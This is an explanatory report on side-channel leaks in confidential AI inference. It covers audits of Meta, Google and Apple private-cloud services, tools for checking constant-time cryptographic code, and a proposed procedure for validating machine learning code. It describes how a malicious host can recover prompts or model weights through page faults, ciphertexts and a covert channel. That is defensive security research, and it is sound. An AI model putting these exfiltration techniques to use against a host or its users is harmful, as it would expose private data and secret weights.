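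The audit covers three other leaks of this kind.

- The length of the encrypted reply reveals roughly how much text the model produced. Meta left this open, arguing that an attacker would learn very little, and only about unidentified users.
- The enclaves' operating system ran without protection against Spectre attacks. Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next, and a Spectre attack uses the traces of these guesses to extract secrets, even from constant-time code. Meta turned the protections on.
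- Meta used a version of the cryptographic library OpenSSL with a known timing leak in one type of signature. It kept this version partly because the newest one was significantly slower. The auditors found that the leak did not directly affect the functions the enclaves used.

Meta chose speed for OpenSSL because it saw no practical attack, even though developers of cryptographic libraries take timing leaks seriously. Companies may therefore be unwilling to accept slower machine learning code.

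### The inference code and the secret weights

Hess and colleagues did not fully analyze the open-source software that ran the language model, and they recommended a separate review of side channels. Meta then replaced much of that software, moving from PyTorch to vLLM. The move resolved a problem with how the enclaves loaded weights.

The problem arose because Meta keeps some of its weights secret. It records a hash of the weights in the public log but shows the file only to outside reviewers who sign a non-disclosure agreement. This secrecy was a risk because the PyTorch servers used a format called pickle, which can contain code as well as numbers. The code runs when a program loads the file, so someone at Meta could have hidden a program among the weights, where the public could not look for it. vLLM doesn't load models in this format.

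The change made the service safer, but it also made the audit weak evidence about the inference code Meta runs now. One framework can leak where another doesn't, as with PyTorch and TensorFlow.

Meta also commissioned an audit from a second security firm, NCC Group (2025), which tested seven privacy and security assurances that Meta had specified. The audit excluded the software's many open-source and private dependencies, a category that would normally include a tokenizer such as tiktoken. The two audits together list 49 findings, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. We can infer from that number how closely the auditors looked at the system around the model, but not whether the model's own code leaks.

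### Google's exception for Google

Google's Private AI Compute lets phones send private data, such as messages or what is on the screen, to Gemini models in the cloud. Enclaves on AMD processors receive each request, assign it to a server and filter the reply. The model runs on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in what the company calls a hardened platform. Google argues that this platform protects data about as well as a typical enclave, because only attested programs can run on it and administrators can't log in.

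Google promises that user data is "not available to anyone other than the user, including Google". Its auditors at NCC Group conclude in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) that the system protects users well against malicious insiders, but not if Google "as a whole organization" decides to expose their data. A central Google system called Borg Prime determines which servers the others should trust, and Google could make it approve an altered server that copies users' data. Google also designs the TPUs and could build a back door into them.

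The auditors consider this unavoidable. The alternatives are to compute on encrypted data or to split the work among several companies so that none of them sees all of it. Both would be far too slow for a modern language model.

That leaves the rogue administrator as the attacker the system is meant to stop, even one who controls the hypervisors on any number of Google's servers. Researchers assume the same attacker when they study side channels in enclaves, so a leak through page faults would defeat Google's stated goal. Yet the 100-person-day audit excluded the AMD-based enclave platform. If the tokenizer runs in one of those enclaves, the host might be able to watch it much as on WhatsApp's servers.

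The main side channels Anderson and colleagues report concern network traffic. Google does not pad messages, so an observer can tell the length of each request and reply. An observer might also identify a user by comparing when requests enter and leave the relay that hides users' addresses. Google replied that this is difficult because requests from many users mix in the relay. The auditors rated the chance of exploitation as low but recommended further measures to make users anonymous.

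Google's service originally discarded a user's data at the end of each session. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) introduces a persistent memory that works across a user's devices. This change may matter for side channels because, if enclaves read the same stored information for many requests, a host could observe it repeatedly and combine the recordings, as attackers already do with weights.

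Newer hardware may close some leaks. Google pairs its TPU 8tx, meant for confidential AI, with AMD's fifth-generation Epyc processors, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. These processors use Zen 5, so Google can turn on ciphertext hiding, but a host could still track memory pages and caches.

### Apple's plan to check the host as well

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers with its own chips. It is now extending the service to Google's data centres, where the models run in Intel TDX virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs. Hornetz and colleagues attacked TDX using page-blocking commands, which a malicious host in those data centres could in principle also use against Apple's software.

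Apple writes that "we do not rely solely on confidential computing technologies" to stop attacks from outside the virtual machine, including side-channel attacks. It also applies the same rules to the host's software as to the software in the enclave. Apple has to approve the software, outsiders can inspect it, and nobody gets special access while it is running. A host would have to run different software to block pages and record which ones the enclave needed. If the attestation works as intended, the user's phone would detect the change and refuse to send data.

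This removes the observer without fixing the leak. It could work against every side channel that needs a malicious hypervisor, including undiscovered ones, and it doesn't require Apple to rewrite its tokenizer. Hornetz and colleagues limit their warning to cases where the hypervisor is "potentially untrusted or compromised".

The drawback is that users have to trust much more code. Enclaves are supposed to make the host's software irrelevant to confidentiality, but under this plan a flaw in the host could let an attacker take control and start watching. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), Apple paid an outside researcher $150,000 for finding a flaw in its Private Cloud Compute system. It was a path traversal, an ordinary software error that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, and did not involve side channels.

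Few companies could copy the plan today. Google and Apple developed open-source host software specifically for this service, as Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) explain in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*. A small company that rents an ordinary confidential virtual machine can't choose the provider's hypervisor. The plan is even less suited to a model that runs on a customer's own servers, because the enclave has to protect the model from the customer, who runs the host.

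Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine in the service. For the most sensitive components, it requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers. It restarts the shared inference software after a short time, which could force a host to repeat preparatory work such as mapping the tokenizer's vocabulary. As of June, Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

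Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) contains an examination by the accounting firm Ernst & Young of the controls over the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute. The examination covers the year to April 2026, which ended before Apple announced the move to Google's data centres.

### After the disclosure to six AI companies

Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) told Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI about their attack in November 2025. Google already knew of the work because it employs several of the researchers. Apple's announcement seven months later addresses this type of attack but does not mention their study, so it is unclear whether the disclosure influenced Apple's design.

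Apple's promise to publish all its binaries may be as important as its control of the host. Whether code leaks often depends on the compiler and its settings, so researchers need the binary and not just the source code. With the binary, an outsider could run the tokenizer on different prompts and compare the memory accesses. Researchers could run similar tests on Meta's published enclave images, although they can't yet rebuild them exactly from source. Google's published hashes let an outsider confirm that two binaries are identical, but not find out what they leak.

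## How is cryptographic code checked for side channels?

Developers of cryptographic libraries follow three rules to keep secrets from affecting what an observer can measure, and they can check their code with automated tools. This has removed many leaks from widely used code, but it has also failed in well-documented ways, partly because compilers undo these protections and partly because many developers don't use the tools.

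### Three rules for constant-time code

According to Geimer, Vergnolle and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Automated Tools for Side-Channel Vulnerabilities Detection*, three things in constant-time code must not depend on a secret:

- The branches the program takes.
- The memory addresses it uses. AES, the most common encryption method, is fast when it looks up values in tables at positions that depend on the key. The disk encryption key that Wilke and colleagues recovered from an AMD machine leaked through such lookups.
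- The numbers it gives to variable-time instructions. On some older ARM chips, a multiplication took two to five cycles, depending on how many zero bytes a number began with.

A constant-time program can take longer to encrypt a long message than a short one, so the name is slightly misleading. The program's running time must not depend on secrets, but the length of a message is usually public.

Suppose a program has to return x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. The obvious solution is an if statement, which breaks the rule on branches. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, give the standard alternative. The program turns the bit into a mask, which is all ones if the bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0, and then calculates:

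result = (x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask)

If x is 0101, y is 0011 and the mask is 1111, the left part is 0101, the right part is 0000 and the result is 0101. With a mask of 0000, the parts are 0000 and 0011, so the result is 0011. The program runs the same instructions in both cases.

Developers can replace a table lookup in a similar way, by reading every entry and using masks to keep the right one. For a 256-entry table, this takes 256 reads instead of one, so developers have often looked for faster compromises. In *SoK*, Brumley (2026) traces the history of these compromises and finds that attackers eventually exploited every one. For example, Intel allowed addresses to depend on a secret as long as they stayed within the same cache line. The CacheBleed attack then recovered an RSA key from OpenSSL through code that Intel had contributed as a defense against an earlier cache attack. A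 developer who protects an enclave only against page faults relies on a similar assumption about what the host can observe.

### ctgrind: treating secrets as uninitialized memory

Adam Langley released ctgrind in 2010 as a small change to Valgrind, a tool that detects when programs use uninitialized memory. Valgrind tracks whether each bit has a defined value. If a program adds an undefined number to a defined one, the sum is undefined too. Valgrind warns when a branch or an address depends on an undefined value.

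With ctgrind, the developer marks the secret key as undefined, even though it has a value. The tool then warns about branches and memory addresses that depend on the key. Because it examines the compiled program, it can also find branches that the compiler added.

The test is fast but can produce too many warnings. Geimer and colleagues ran it on one form of RSA decryption in OpenSSL, and it reported 546 problems in under two seconds. OpenSSL mixes random numbers into this calculation, a defense called blinding that makes the reported leaks unexploitable in practice. The developer still has to check which warnings matter.

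The tool checks only the code that runs during the test, which may differ from the code that runs in practice. Valgrind doesn't support every processor instruction, and it reports only the ones it supports when a program checks which are available. In the same study, OpenSSL therefore used an older, leaky version of a function that it rarely uses on real machines.

The original tool also ignores variable-time instructions. Such an instruction caused KyberSlash, a leak in many implementations of the encryption method Kyber, including the one by its designers. They had written a division by a fixed number and expected the compiler to replace it with faster instructions. Some compilers kept the division, whose running time depended on the secret. Researchers have since extended Valgrind to look for variable-time instructions.

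### dudect: timing the function

The tool dudect measures how long a function takes with two groups of secrets. One group uses the same secret every time, and the other uses a new random one for each measurement. A statistical test then compares the average times:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

For each group, m is the average time, s is the standard deviation and n is the number of measurements. Suppose the averages are 1,002 and 1,000 cycles and both standard deviations are 50. With 1,000 measurements per group, t is about 0.9, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 per group, t is about 8.9, and the difference is almost certainly real. A test that finds no leak therefore shows only that any leak was too small to detect with that number of measurements.

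This method needs no list of slow instructions, so it can detect timing differences that nobody anticipated. It doesn't show where they come from, though, and it may miss a leak that occurs only for rare secrets.

The main weakness of dudect for enclaves is that it measures only the total time, while a host can observe individual pages and cache lines. Geimer and colleagues tested a version of AES in OpenSSL that looks up table entries at key-dependent addresses. ctgrind reported 36 problems, but dudect found nothing in an hour, because OpenSSL loads the tables into the cache before using them. A malicious host could evict the tables from the cache and observe the lookups.

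### Microwalk: comparing traces

Microwalk runs a program with several different secrets, records every branch and memory address, and compares the resulting traces. These traces are similar to those an enclave's host collects, but more detailed. The tool DATA also compares traces.

Microwalk then calculates how much the trace reveals about the secret. If 16 equally likely secrets produce 16 different traces, an observer can tell the secrets apart and learns log₂(16) = 4 bits. If all the traces are the same, the observer learns nothing.

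Microwalk reports only differences that occur during the test. Geimer and colleagues found that it missed an early exit in the signing code of BearSSL, a small, security-focused library, because the code exits early only if the key is invalid, and all the test keys were valid. That branch was harmless, but Microwalk could miss a harmful one for the same reason.

### ct-verif: proving that no secret matters

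ct-verif tries to prove that any two runs of a program with the same public inputs but different secrets take the same branches and use the same memory addresses. A successful proof covers every possible secret, not just those tried in tests.

A ct-verif proof covers only the leaks that the tool models. The tool also checks the compiler's intermediate form of the program, so it can't detect a branch that the compiler adds later.

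Binsec/Rel avoids this second problem by analyzing the finished binary, but it works less well on complicated code. Geimer and colleagues ran its newer version with a one-hour limit for each test. It verified OpenSSL's implementation of Ed25519, a signature method, in 26 seconds, but did not finish any of five tests of RSA decryption.

### CipherH: looking for repeated ciphertexts

These four tools don't check for the ciphertext side channel on AMD machines, which constant-time code does not close. *CipherH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2023) checks for it in two steps. It first follows the secrets through a running program to find the functions that handle them. It then analyzes each of these functions, treating the secrets as algebraic unknowns, to determine whether the ciphertexts could reveal something about the secrets.

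Deng and colleagues found more than 200 vulnerable places in the RSA and elliptic-curve code of OpenSSL, Mbed TLS and WolfSSL. Developers confirmed or fixed the representative cases that the team reported.

### Which known flaws do the tools find?

Geimer and colleagues classified 34 tools and tested several on flaws that researchers had already found by hand. They ran each tool on the whole operation that contained the flaw, because a developer wouldn't know in advance which function to suspect.

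| Operation with a known flaw | ctgrind | Microwalk | dudect | Binsec/Rel2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing in OpenSSL | Missed | Found | No result | Declared secure |
| RSA key generation in OpenSSL | Missed | Found | No result | Declared secure |
| RSA key validation in Mbed TLS | Found | Found | Timing difference | Missed, ran out of time |
| Decryption in Libgcrypt | Found | Missed | Timing difference | Missed, ran out of time |

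In both OpenSSL cases, the program creates the secret while it runs, so the researchers had no input to mark as secret. Binsec/Rel2 reported these operations as secure for the same reason. A developer could mark the secret inside the library's code, but would first have to know that it was there. No single tool found all four flaws, but Microwalk and ctgrind together did.

### Do developers use them?

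Jancar, Fourné and colleagues (2022), in *They’re not that hard to mitigate*, surveyed 44 developers of 27 well-known cryptographic libraries. The developers knew about timing attacks and how serious they could be, but often prioritized other problems because they expected protection to take a huge amount of work. Geimer and colleagues, citing the survey, count six libraries that ran constant-time tests, five of them with ctgrind.

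Some of the same researchers then studied why people avoid the tools. In *These results must be false*, Fourné, De Almeida Braga and colleagues gave 24 computer science students up to 16 hours to work with six tools, first on short exercises and then on real libraries. All the libraries had known violations of the constant-time rules, but 12 of the students said they couldn't find any.

The tool with the strongest guarantee, ct-verif, was also the hardest to use. It scored 31 after the exercises on a standard usability scale, where a score above 68 is better than average. timecop, a maintained tool that works like ctgrind, scored 71. Ten students never got their tool to run on a real library, and six of those were using ct-verif.

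Professional developers would know their own code better than these students did. But the researchers had installed the tools and written tutorials for them, so the students skipped some of the work a developer would face.

### When the compiler puts the branch back

A compiler may recognize that a calculation with masks chooses between two values, and replace it with a branch because that is faster. To find out how often this happens, Schneider and colleagues compiled eight cryptographic libraries into 6,608 binaries, covering six kinds of processor, many versions of the compilers GCC and LLVM, and seven optimization levels. They ran 44,604 experiments, each on one cryptographic function in one binary, and compared eight traces per experiment.

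The researchers reported leaks to the developers of five of the eight libraries. Some leaks were already in the source code, but compilers had introduced others, even in code whose developers had proved the source free of such leaks. The problem occurred with every compiler and optimization level they tested, but was less common on mainstream processors, including x86-64, the type that Intel and AMD enclaves run on. The researchers think this is because developers pay more attention to those processors. The true number of leaks may be higher, because eight traces can't cover every case and the tool didn't vary the random numbers that some functions generate.

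One such leak, Clangover, affected the reference implementation of ML-KEM, the standardized form of Kyber. The source code made a constant-time selection, but the Clang compiler turned it into a branch on secret data. Brumley points out that tools checking only the source code correctly report it as constant-time.

Compiler developers are working on the problem. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes __builtin_ct_select, a new instruction programmers can use to tell Clang to keep a selection free of branches. Brumley considers this fragile because it covers only some cases and developers have to choose to use it.

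The developers of Botan, another cryptographic library, check for leaks more directly by testing the compiled code. According to Botan's *Threat Model*, they automatically run a test like ctgrind on builds from GCC and Clang, for two kinds of processor and several optimization levels. Botan was still among the five libraries with leaks, perhaps because Schneider and colleagues tested more processors and compiler versions.

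### What certificates and security policies leave out

A buyer may rely on a certificate instead of examining the code. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, builds on the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, which has four security levels. The side-channel tests are in a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17825 (2024), and apply only to levels 3 and 4. A certificate for level 1 or 2 is therefore no evidence that a module would pass them.

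ISO/IEC calls its method a "push-button" approach, meaning its tests are repeatable and not too expensive. Testers measure the module through the inputs and outputs at its boundary. An enclave's host can observe more, so even a module that passes could leak information to the host.

Under OpenSSL's *Security Policy*, the developers do not consider the library secure against side-channel attacks from the "same physical system", which include attacks by an enclave's host. The policy also excludes processor flaws and attacks that measure power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. The developers may still fix such leaks, but they don't issue a CVE, the public identifier that companies use to track security flaws. A model owner who relies on CVEs to decide when to update might therefore never hear of a leak that matters in an enclave.

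This policy dates from 2019. Brumley notes that in 2018 OpenSSL still issued two CVEs for controlled-channel attacks on its signature code. OpenSSL (2022) later decided not to change its code in response to several possible Spectre attacks, though it acknowledged that such attacks matter most for code in enclaves.

Cryptographic libraries have different policies on side channels. Botan's developers consider attackers on the same processor, and discuss a host that single-steps an SGX enclave as a stronger version of that attacker. They exclude Spectre, partly because the defenses have very high overhead. Mbed TLS's developers warn users that its block ciphers, including AES, are not yet fully protected.

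### How much has this improved cryptographic code?

*Did we learn from LLC Side Channel Attacks?* (2017) found that 12 of 24 default implementations in popular cryptographic libraries leaked enough through the cache for an attacker to recover the key. Nobody seems to have repeated this count with the same method, so progress since then is hard to measure.

The most heavily tested code appears to have become safer. When Geimer and colleagues ran their tools on BearSSL's constant-time version of AES and OpenSSL's version of the ChaCha20 cipher, none of the tools reported a leak. They also reviewed flaws published between 2017 and 2022 and found that most were known kinds of mistakes in new places. The new kinds of flaws were in recent protocols or small helper functions, not in the usual encryption routines.

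Developers have often overlooked the code around those routines. For example, several libraries read private keys from text files using a lookup table, and the table addresses they accessed revealed parts of the key before any encryption began. The developers of BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL, removed this leak in 2017, before researchers published an attack. But Brumley has now found a different leak in how both BoringSSL and OpenSSL load keys, and it is much stronger in BoringSSL.

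Adopting these methods would probably give machine learning developers fewer known leaks and a common standard for judging code, but it wouldn't prove that no leaks remain. Botan's developers write that a software library alone can't guarantee the absence of side channels, which can be verified only for "a specific compiled binary on a specific hardware platform".

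## What would side-channel validation of machine learning code require?

Side-channel validation would require a list of the secrets, a precise assumption about what the host can observe, and tests of the exact program that runs in the enclave. Spielman and colleagues call for "stricter side-channel validation of machine learning implementations" but do not set out a procedure. Most of what one would need already exists. Cryptographers have defined the condition that leak-free code must meet, and other researchers have built tools that record what a host can observe of a whole confidential virtual machine.

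Validation looks manageable for an ordinary dense neural network, which does nearly the same arithmetic for every input. It is much harder for a server that saves time by treating inputs differently.

### What has to stay the same

The condition divides everything the program handles into public facts, p, and secrets, s. For the same public facts and any two secrets s and s′, the host must observe the same thing:

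Trace(p, s) = Trace(p, s′)

Suppose the owner wants to protect the weights. The architecture can be public, and so can the input, since the attacker may have chosen it. If a neuron has one input of 20 and no bias, a weight of 0.5 gives a sum of 10 and a weight of 1 gives a sum of 20. A program that calls an exponential function for the first sum but not for the second fails validation, because the two weights produce different traces.

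The leakage model defines what goes into the trace. The trace might include only memory pages, or also cache lines, instruction counts, ciphertexts and the time each instruction takes. A program can pass under one leakage model and fail under another. For example, a test that recorded only pages could have missed the instruction counts that revealed the weights in Spielman and colleagues' attack on SGX.

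Some results reveal themselves even though they depend on secrets. For example, the length of a language model's reply depends on the prompt and the weights, but it is visible because the program runs once more for every token it produces. The developer can treat the length as public and compare only secrets that lead to equally long replies, or pad every reply to the same length. Users need to know which the developer chose, because they might otherwise assume that a program that passed validation also hides the length.

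Programs that use random numbers need a slightly different condition, because two runs can differ even when the secret is the same. The probability of each trace must be the same whatever the secret is. For example, a program that needs a random number from 0 to 9 might draw one from 0 to 15 and try again if it gets 10 or more. The host may see how many attempts this took, but learns nothing about the number, since all ten are equally likely after any number of attempts. Unruh helped to develop a formal definition that covers such programs, and a machine-checked proof that one of them doesn't leak even though it isn't constant-time. Machine learning needs this version because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

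### A procedure in eight steps

A full procedure would have eight steps. Researchers have carried out some of them, and the others are inferences from known attacks.

1. List the secrets and the public facts. Spielman and colleagues do this for weights and biases, and treat the code and architecture as known. A service that handles private prompts needs a second test with the prompts and replies as secrets.
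2. Choose a leakage model that fits the processor. Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2026) designed their toolkit, *SNPeek*, so that a developer can record pages, cache lines, ciphertexts and performance counters in different combinations.
3. Build the program with the settings that will ship, and test that binary. The reason comes from Spielman and colleagues' survey, in which the same relu function leaked at one compiler setting and not at another.
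4. Find every path that the host can force the program to take. This is an inference from the attack in which a host falsely reports that the processor has no AVX instructions. The tester has to run the program with and without AVX, and also check its error handling and its response to inputs such as infinity.
5. Run the program with different secrets and compare the traces. Some cryptographic tools already work this way. The secrets should produce values on both sides of every known threshold, which is an inference from how rarely some paths run. If one run in a million takes a certain path, 10,000 random runs have only a 1% chance of reaching it.
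6. Repair the code wherever the traces differ, then test the whole program again. Zhang and colleagues repaired one stage of a program and found that an earlier stage still leaked.
7. Repeat the tests for every release. Daniel Moghimi, who worked on SNPeek, calls for such continuous evaluation in his conference slides. It is reasonable to infer that a new compiler, processor or firmware version also calls for new tests.
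8. Publish the results together with the enclave's measurement. The owner or user can then check, through remote attestation, that the enclave is running the tested build. This step is an inference from how attestation works.

The last step helps only if the enclave runs no untested code. Zhang and colleagues examined a service that lets advertisers run their own small programs on private data inside an enclave. They wrote a malicious program that changed a different block of memory for each value it sent. The host watched the ciphertexts and received 497 kilobits per second without errors. At that rate, a program with access to a model of one billion 16-bit weights could send them all out in about nine hours. Testing the service beforehand would not prevent this, because the malicious program arrives afterwards.

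### Rewriting TensorFlow Lite's sigmoid

The sigmoid code that Spielman and colleagues attacked is a good example because it is short. It handles a neuron's sum, x, in one of three ways:

| Sum | Result |
|---|---|
| Above 16.619 | 1 |
| Below −9 | eˣ |
| Anything else | 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) |

A host that counts instructions can determine which case applies. One call can reveal at most log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits, through these branches. That maximum requires all three cases to be equally likely, which they would not be in ordinary use. If 98% of sums are in the middle range and 1% are at each end, a call reveals about 0.16 bits on average.

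An attacker who chooses the inputs learns much more, because each step of a binary search reveals about one bit. Branches inside the exponential function can reveal more.

The simplest repair is to use the third formula for every sum, which hardly changes the results. For sums above about 16.64, e⁻ˣ is so small that 1 + e⁻ˣ rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the formula returns 1 anyway. But for sums below about −88.72, e⁻ˣ overflows and a typical exponential function returns early, which brings the leak back.

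A more thorough version limits the sum first and calculates the exponential itself:

1. Replace x with min(max(x, −80), 17).
2. Find k, the whole number nearest to −x / ln 2, and the remainder r = −x − k × ln 2.
3. Approximate eʳ with the polynomial 1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6 + …, always using the same number of terms.
4. Multiply the result by 2ᵏ to get e⁻ˣ. The program can do this by writing k into the bits that store the number's exponent.
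5. Return 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

For x = −2, k is 3 and r is −0.0794. The polynomial gives about 0.9236, and multiplying by 2³ gives 7.389. The result is 1 / 8.389, or 0.1192, which is correct. Every other sum goes through the same steps. Spielman and colleagues recommend bitwise operations and conditional moves for such repairs, but this rewrite is an illustration rather than published code.

The developer then has to retest several things.

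- The compiler may turn min and max into branches. Tyvodar and colleagues had similar trouble with the limits of sigmoid on an ARM chip.
- The program may contain another version of sigmoid for processors without AVX, and the repair has to cover that one too.
- If the leakage model includes time, the tester has to measure the division. Sums extremely close to zero also need a test, because they can still produce subnormal numbers.
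- On an AMD machine with readable ciphertexts, the function still leaks, because all sums above 17 give exactly the same result.
- The model's accuracy needs a check, although the changes to the results are tiny. Sums below −80 now all give about 1.8 × 10⁻³⁵.

### Measuring leaks from a whole virtual machine

A confidential virtual machine contains an operating system, a server program and a framework as well as activation functions. SNPeek records the whole machine's activity from outside, as a malicious host would. The tool still appears under the name Farfetch'd in the summary on Google's research page.

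SNPeek runs on AMD SEV-SNP machines and uses page faults to record which pages the virtual machine accesses, ignoring those that probably belong to the operating system. At each page fault, the tool can also check the cache and compare the page's 256 ciphertext blocks with their earlier values. To record only one part of the program, the developer places special code before and after it that signals the hypervisor to start and stop recording.

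Zhang and colleagues measure a leak by how well an attacker can use it to guess. The attacker knows that a secret is one of two equally likely values, sees the trace of one run and picks one of them. The score, called the normalized advantage, is:

advantage = 2 × (share of correct guesses − 0.5)

Guessing at random gives an advantage of 0, and always being right gives 1. An attacker who is right 90% of the time has an advantage of 0.8. The measure subtracts the success rate of a blind guess because some secrets are easy to guess. If 60% of visits go to the same website, someone who always names that site is right 60% of the time without any side channel.

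SNPeek makes the guesses with two kinds of classifier. One uses simple statistics, such as the number of different pages in the trace, and helps the developer locate the leak. The other, a neural network with about 750,000 parameters, reads the sequence of events. It often detects more, but its results are harder to interpret.

Zhang and colleagues first tested two programs that look up an entry in a 1,000-entry database without revealing which one the user wants. The attacker had to distinguish ten lookups of the first entry from nine lookups of the first and one of the last. One program scanned the whole database with constant-time code. The other used the oblivious memory that the messaging service Signal developed for its enclaves, which hides where the program reads and writes. The table gives the neural network's advantage.

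| Program | Pages only | Pages and ciphertexts |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-time scan | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Signal's oblivious memory | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Both programs looked safe until the researchers included ciphertexts in the attacker's observations. The attacker was then right 90% of the time for the scan and 66% for Signal's code. Signal wrote its code for SGX, where the host's software can't read ciphertexts, so the result doesn't show that Signal's own service leaks.

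An advantage of 0.03 means 51.5% correct guesses. The researchers recorded 1,500 traces for each of the two cases and kept a fifth of them, 600 in total, for the final test. With 600 guesses, chance alone typically moves the measured advantage by about 0.04, so the true advantage could easily be zero.

But a real advantage of 0.03 would also be hard to notice in such a test, and it could matter for weights. A host can run the model repeatedly with the same weights. If its guesses were independent, a majority vote over 10,000 runs at 51.5% accuracy would be right more than 99% of the time. An owner therefore needs many more test runs to protect weights than to protect a prompt that a user sends only once.

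### When one repair exposes another leak

SNPeek also found leaks in TensorFlow Federated, a framework that combines data from many people's devices. Zhang and colleagues tested the part that counts common entries, which Google uses to find new words for its Gboard keyboard. The program is supposed to report only frequent entries and add random noise, so that nobody can tell what any one person sent.

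The researchers wrote a smaller version of the program to study the leak. The attacker submits the same web address 99 times, and the victim submits either that address or a different one. A different address adds a second row to the program's table, so the program runs the noise calculation one more time. SNPeek distinguished the two cases every time by the number of page accesses.

Padding the table to the largest possible size would hide the extra row, but would be extremely slow. The researchers instead added a random number of dummy rows, so that the host can't be sure whether one more row came from the victim. This gives the row count a form of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what others see. With equally likely secrets, the attacker's chance of a correct guess is then at most:

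0.5 + (e^ε − 1) / 4 + δ / 2

The developer chooses ε and δ, and smaller values mean stronger protection. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the limit is about 52.6%. This adds about 200 dummy rows on average, a small overhead for a service that counts data from 10,000 people or more.

Tests with SNPeek confirmed that the repair worked for the noise stage at small enough values of ε. In the earlier stage, where the program fills the table, the tool could still distinguish the two cases by how often the program used each page. The mathematical limit covered only the number of rows, so it did not apply to this second leak, and Zhang and colleagues left its repair to future work. They reported their findings to the maintainers of all three projects they tested, who acknowledged the security impact and said they were working on stronger protection.

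### Test tools for Intel machines and neural networks

TDXRay, the tool that Hornetz and colleagues used to recover prompts, can do a similar job on Intel TDX. It records which pages or cache lines an unmodified virtual machine accesses, and a developer can load it into the host's Linux system without a rebuild. To save time, the developer can first find the 2 MB regions of memory whose use depends on the secret, then split only those into 4 KiB pages.

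Testing is easier than attacking because the developer controls the virtual machine and can simply look up where the vocabulary is in memory.

The test tool itself also needs testing, since a broken one would report no leaks even if the code had them. Hornetz and colleagues' trial on an old encryption routine could serve as this test. Their method based on hardware transactions needed only 100 encryptions per input byte value, while their timing method needed 2,000 and still failed in 0.6% of trials. A developer could run this trial on each new machine before testing a model, and use the more reliable method.

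Neither tool fully covers the leak that exposed weights in SGX. TDXRay doesn't count instructions. SNPeek supports single-stepping, but Zhang and colleagues left it out of their evaluation because it was too slow. One of their test programs took 0.46 milliseconds on its own, 0.56 seconds with page tracking and 8.67 seconds with single-stepping. On older AMD processors, SNPeek can instead read a count of executed instructions at each page fault, which might reveal the exponential function's different paths with much less slowdown.

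Spielman and colleagues published their TensorFlow Microlite enclave for SGX as a benchmark for attacks and defenses. Anyone who fixes an activation function can run the original attack on it to see whether the instruction counts still vary.

*Beyond TVLA* (March 2026) proposes a leakage test specifically for neural networks. TVLA, a standard method, usually compares averages, as dudect does. *Beyond TVLA* uses the Anderson–Darling test, which compares whole distributions. Suppose a function always takes 100 cycles for one secret, and takes 90 or 110 cycles with equal probability for another. Both averages are 100, so comparing averages finds nothing, but the distributions differ. The paper builds largely on research into power and electromagnetic measurements, but the same kind of test could in principle compare instruction counts or times from an enclave.

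None of these tools can determine on its own whether a PyTorch model is safe. The developer still has to choose the secrets, find the paths and interpret the differences.

### What data-oblivious machine learning costs

A data-oblivious program's sequence of memory accesses looks the same whatever the secret data. Researchers have written machine learning code like this for about a decade. Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues (2016) designed data-oblivious versions of several algorithms for SGX, including neural networks, decision trees and a method for grouping similar records. The overhead was small for neural networks and much larger for decision trees. This makes sense because a neural network already does almost the same work for every input, whereas a decision tree saves time by following only one path.

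*Privado* (2018) automated the process for neural networks. It takes a description of a trained model and generates a compact SGX enclave program whose memory accesses do not depend on the input. Across 11 networks, this made inference about 17% slower on average.

The tokenizer is a harder case because its purpose is to look things up. Hornetz and colleagues replaced the hash table for Llama 3.2's vocabulary with a data-oblivious map, in which all lookups look the same to the host. The new map was 52 to 369 times slower, but each token still took only microseconds, far less time than the network needs to process a short prompt. At 5 microseconds per token, a 1,000-token prompt would take 5 milliseconds.

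The map stores every token in a space of the same size, so the owner has to choose a maximum length. The longest token in the vocabulary is 128 bytes. A limit of 32 bytes excludes 3,976 tokens, which made up only 0.0018% of the tokens in a large collection of Wikipedia articles. A limit of 8 bytes would exclude 10% of them. Very short limits also slow the tokenizer relative to the ordinary version, because it has to look up and join more pieces.

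These measurements come from a desktop processor rather than an enclave, and they cover only the token lookups. For long prompts, Hornetz and colleagues expect that a different cryptographic technique would be more efficient. They also consider a repair with less overhead, using a secret, random hash function. The attacker would then have to work out the secret before reading any tokens, but other attacks might work without it.

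The new map may not fully fix the leak either. It hides which token the program looks up, but the number of lookups can depend on the text, because the tokenizer tries different combinations of pieces for different words. The host might learn something from the length of the trace. This is an inference from how the tokenizer works, and a developer could check it by running TDXRay on two prompts of the same length. If the number of lookups differs, the tokenizer would need to add dummy lookups to reach a fixed total.

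### A proof instead of a test

A proof can cover secrets and paths that tests miss. *Assume but Verify* (2023) presents Verdeca, a method for proving what a program may reveal, and applies it to a small program that learns from sensitive data such as income or medical records. The program repeatedly adjusts a linear model and adds noise to protect the people in the data. The paper reports a machine-checked proof that the verified part is constant-time.

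That part has 315 lines of code. Code and proof together come to 1,108 lines, so each line of code needed about 2.5 lines of proof. At the same ratio, a framework with a million lines of code would need about 2.5 million lines of proof, and complicated code may well need more.

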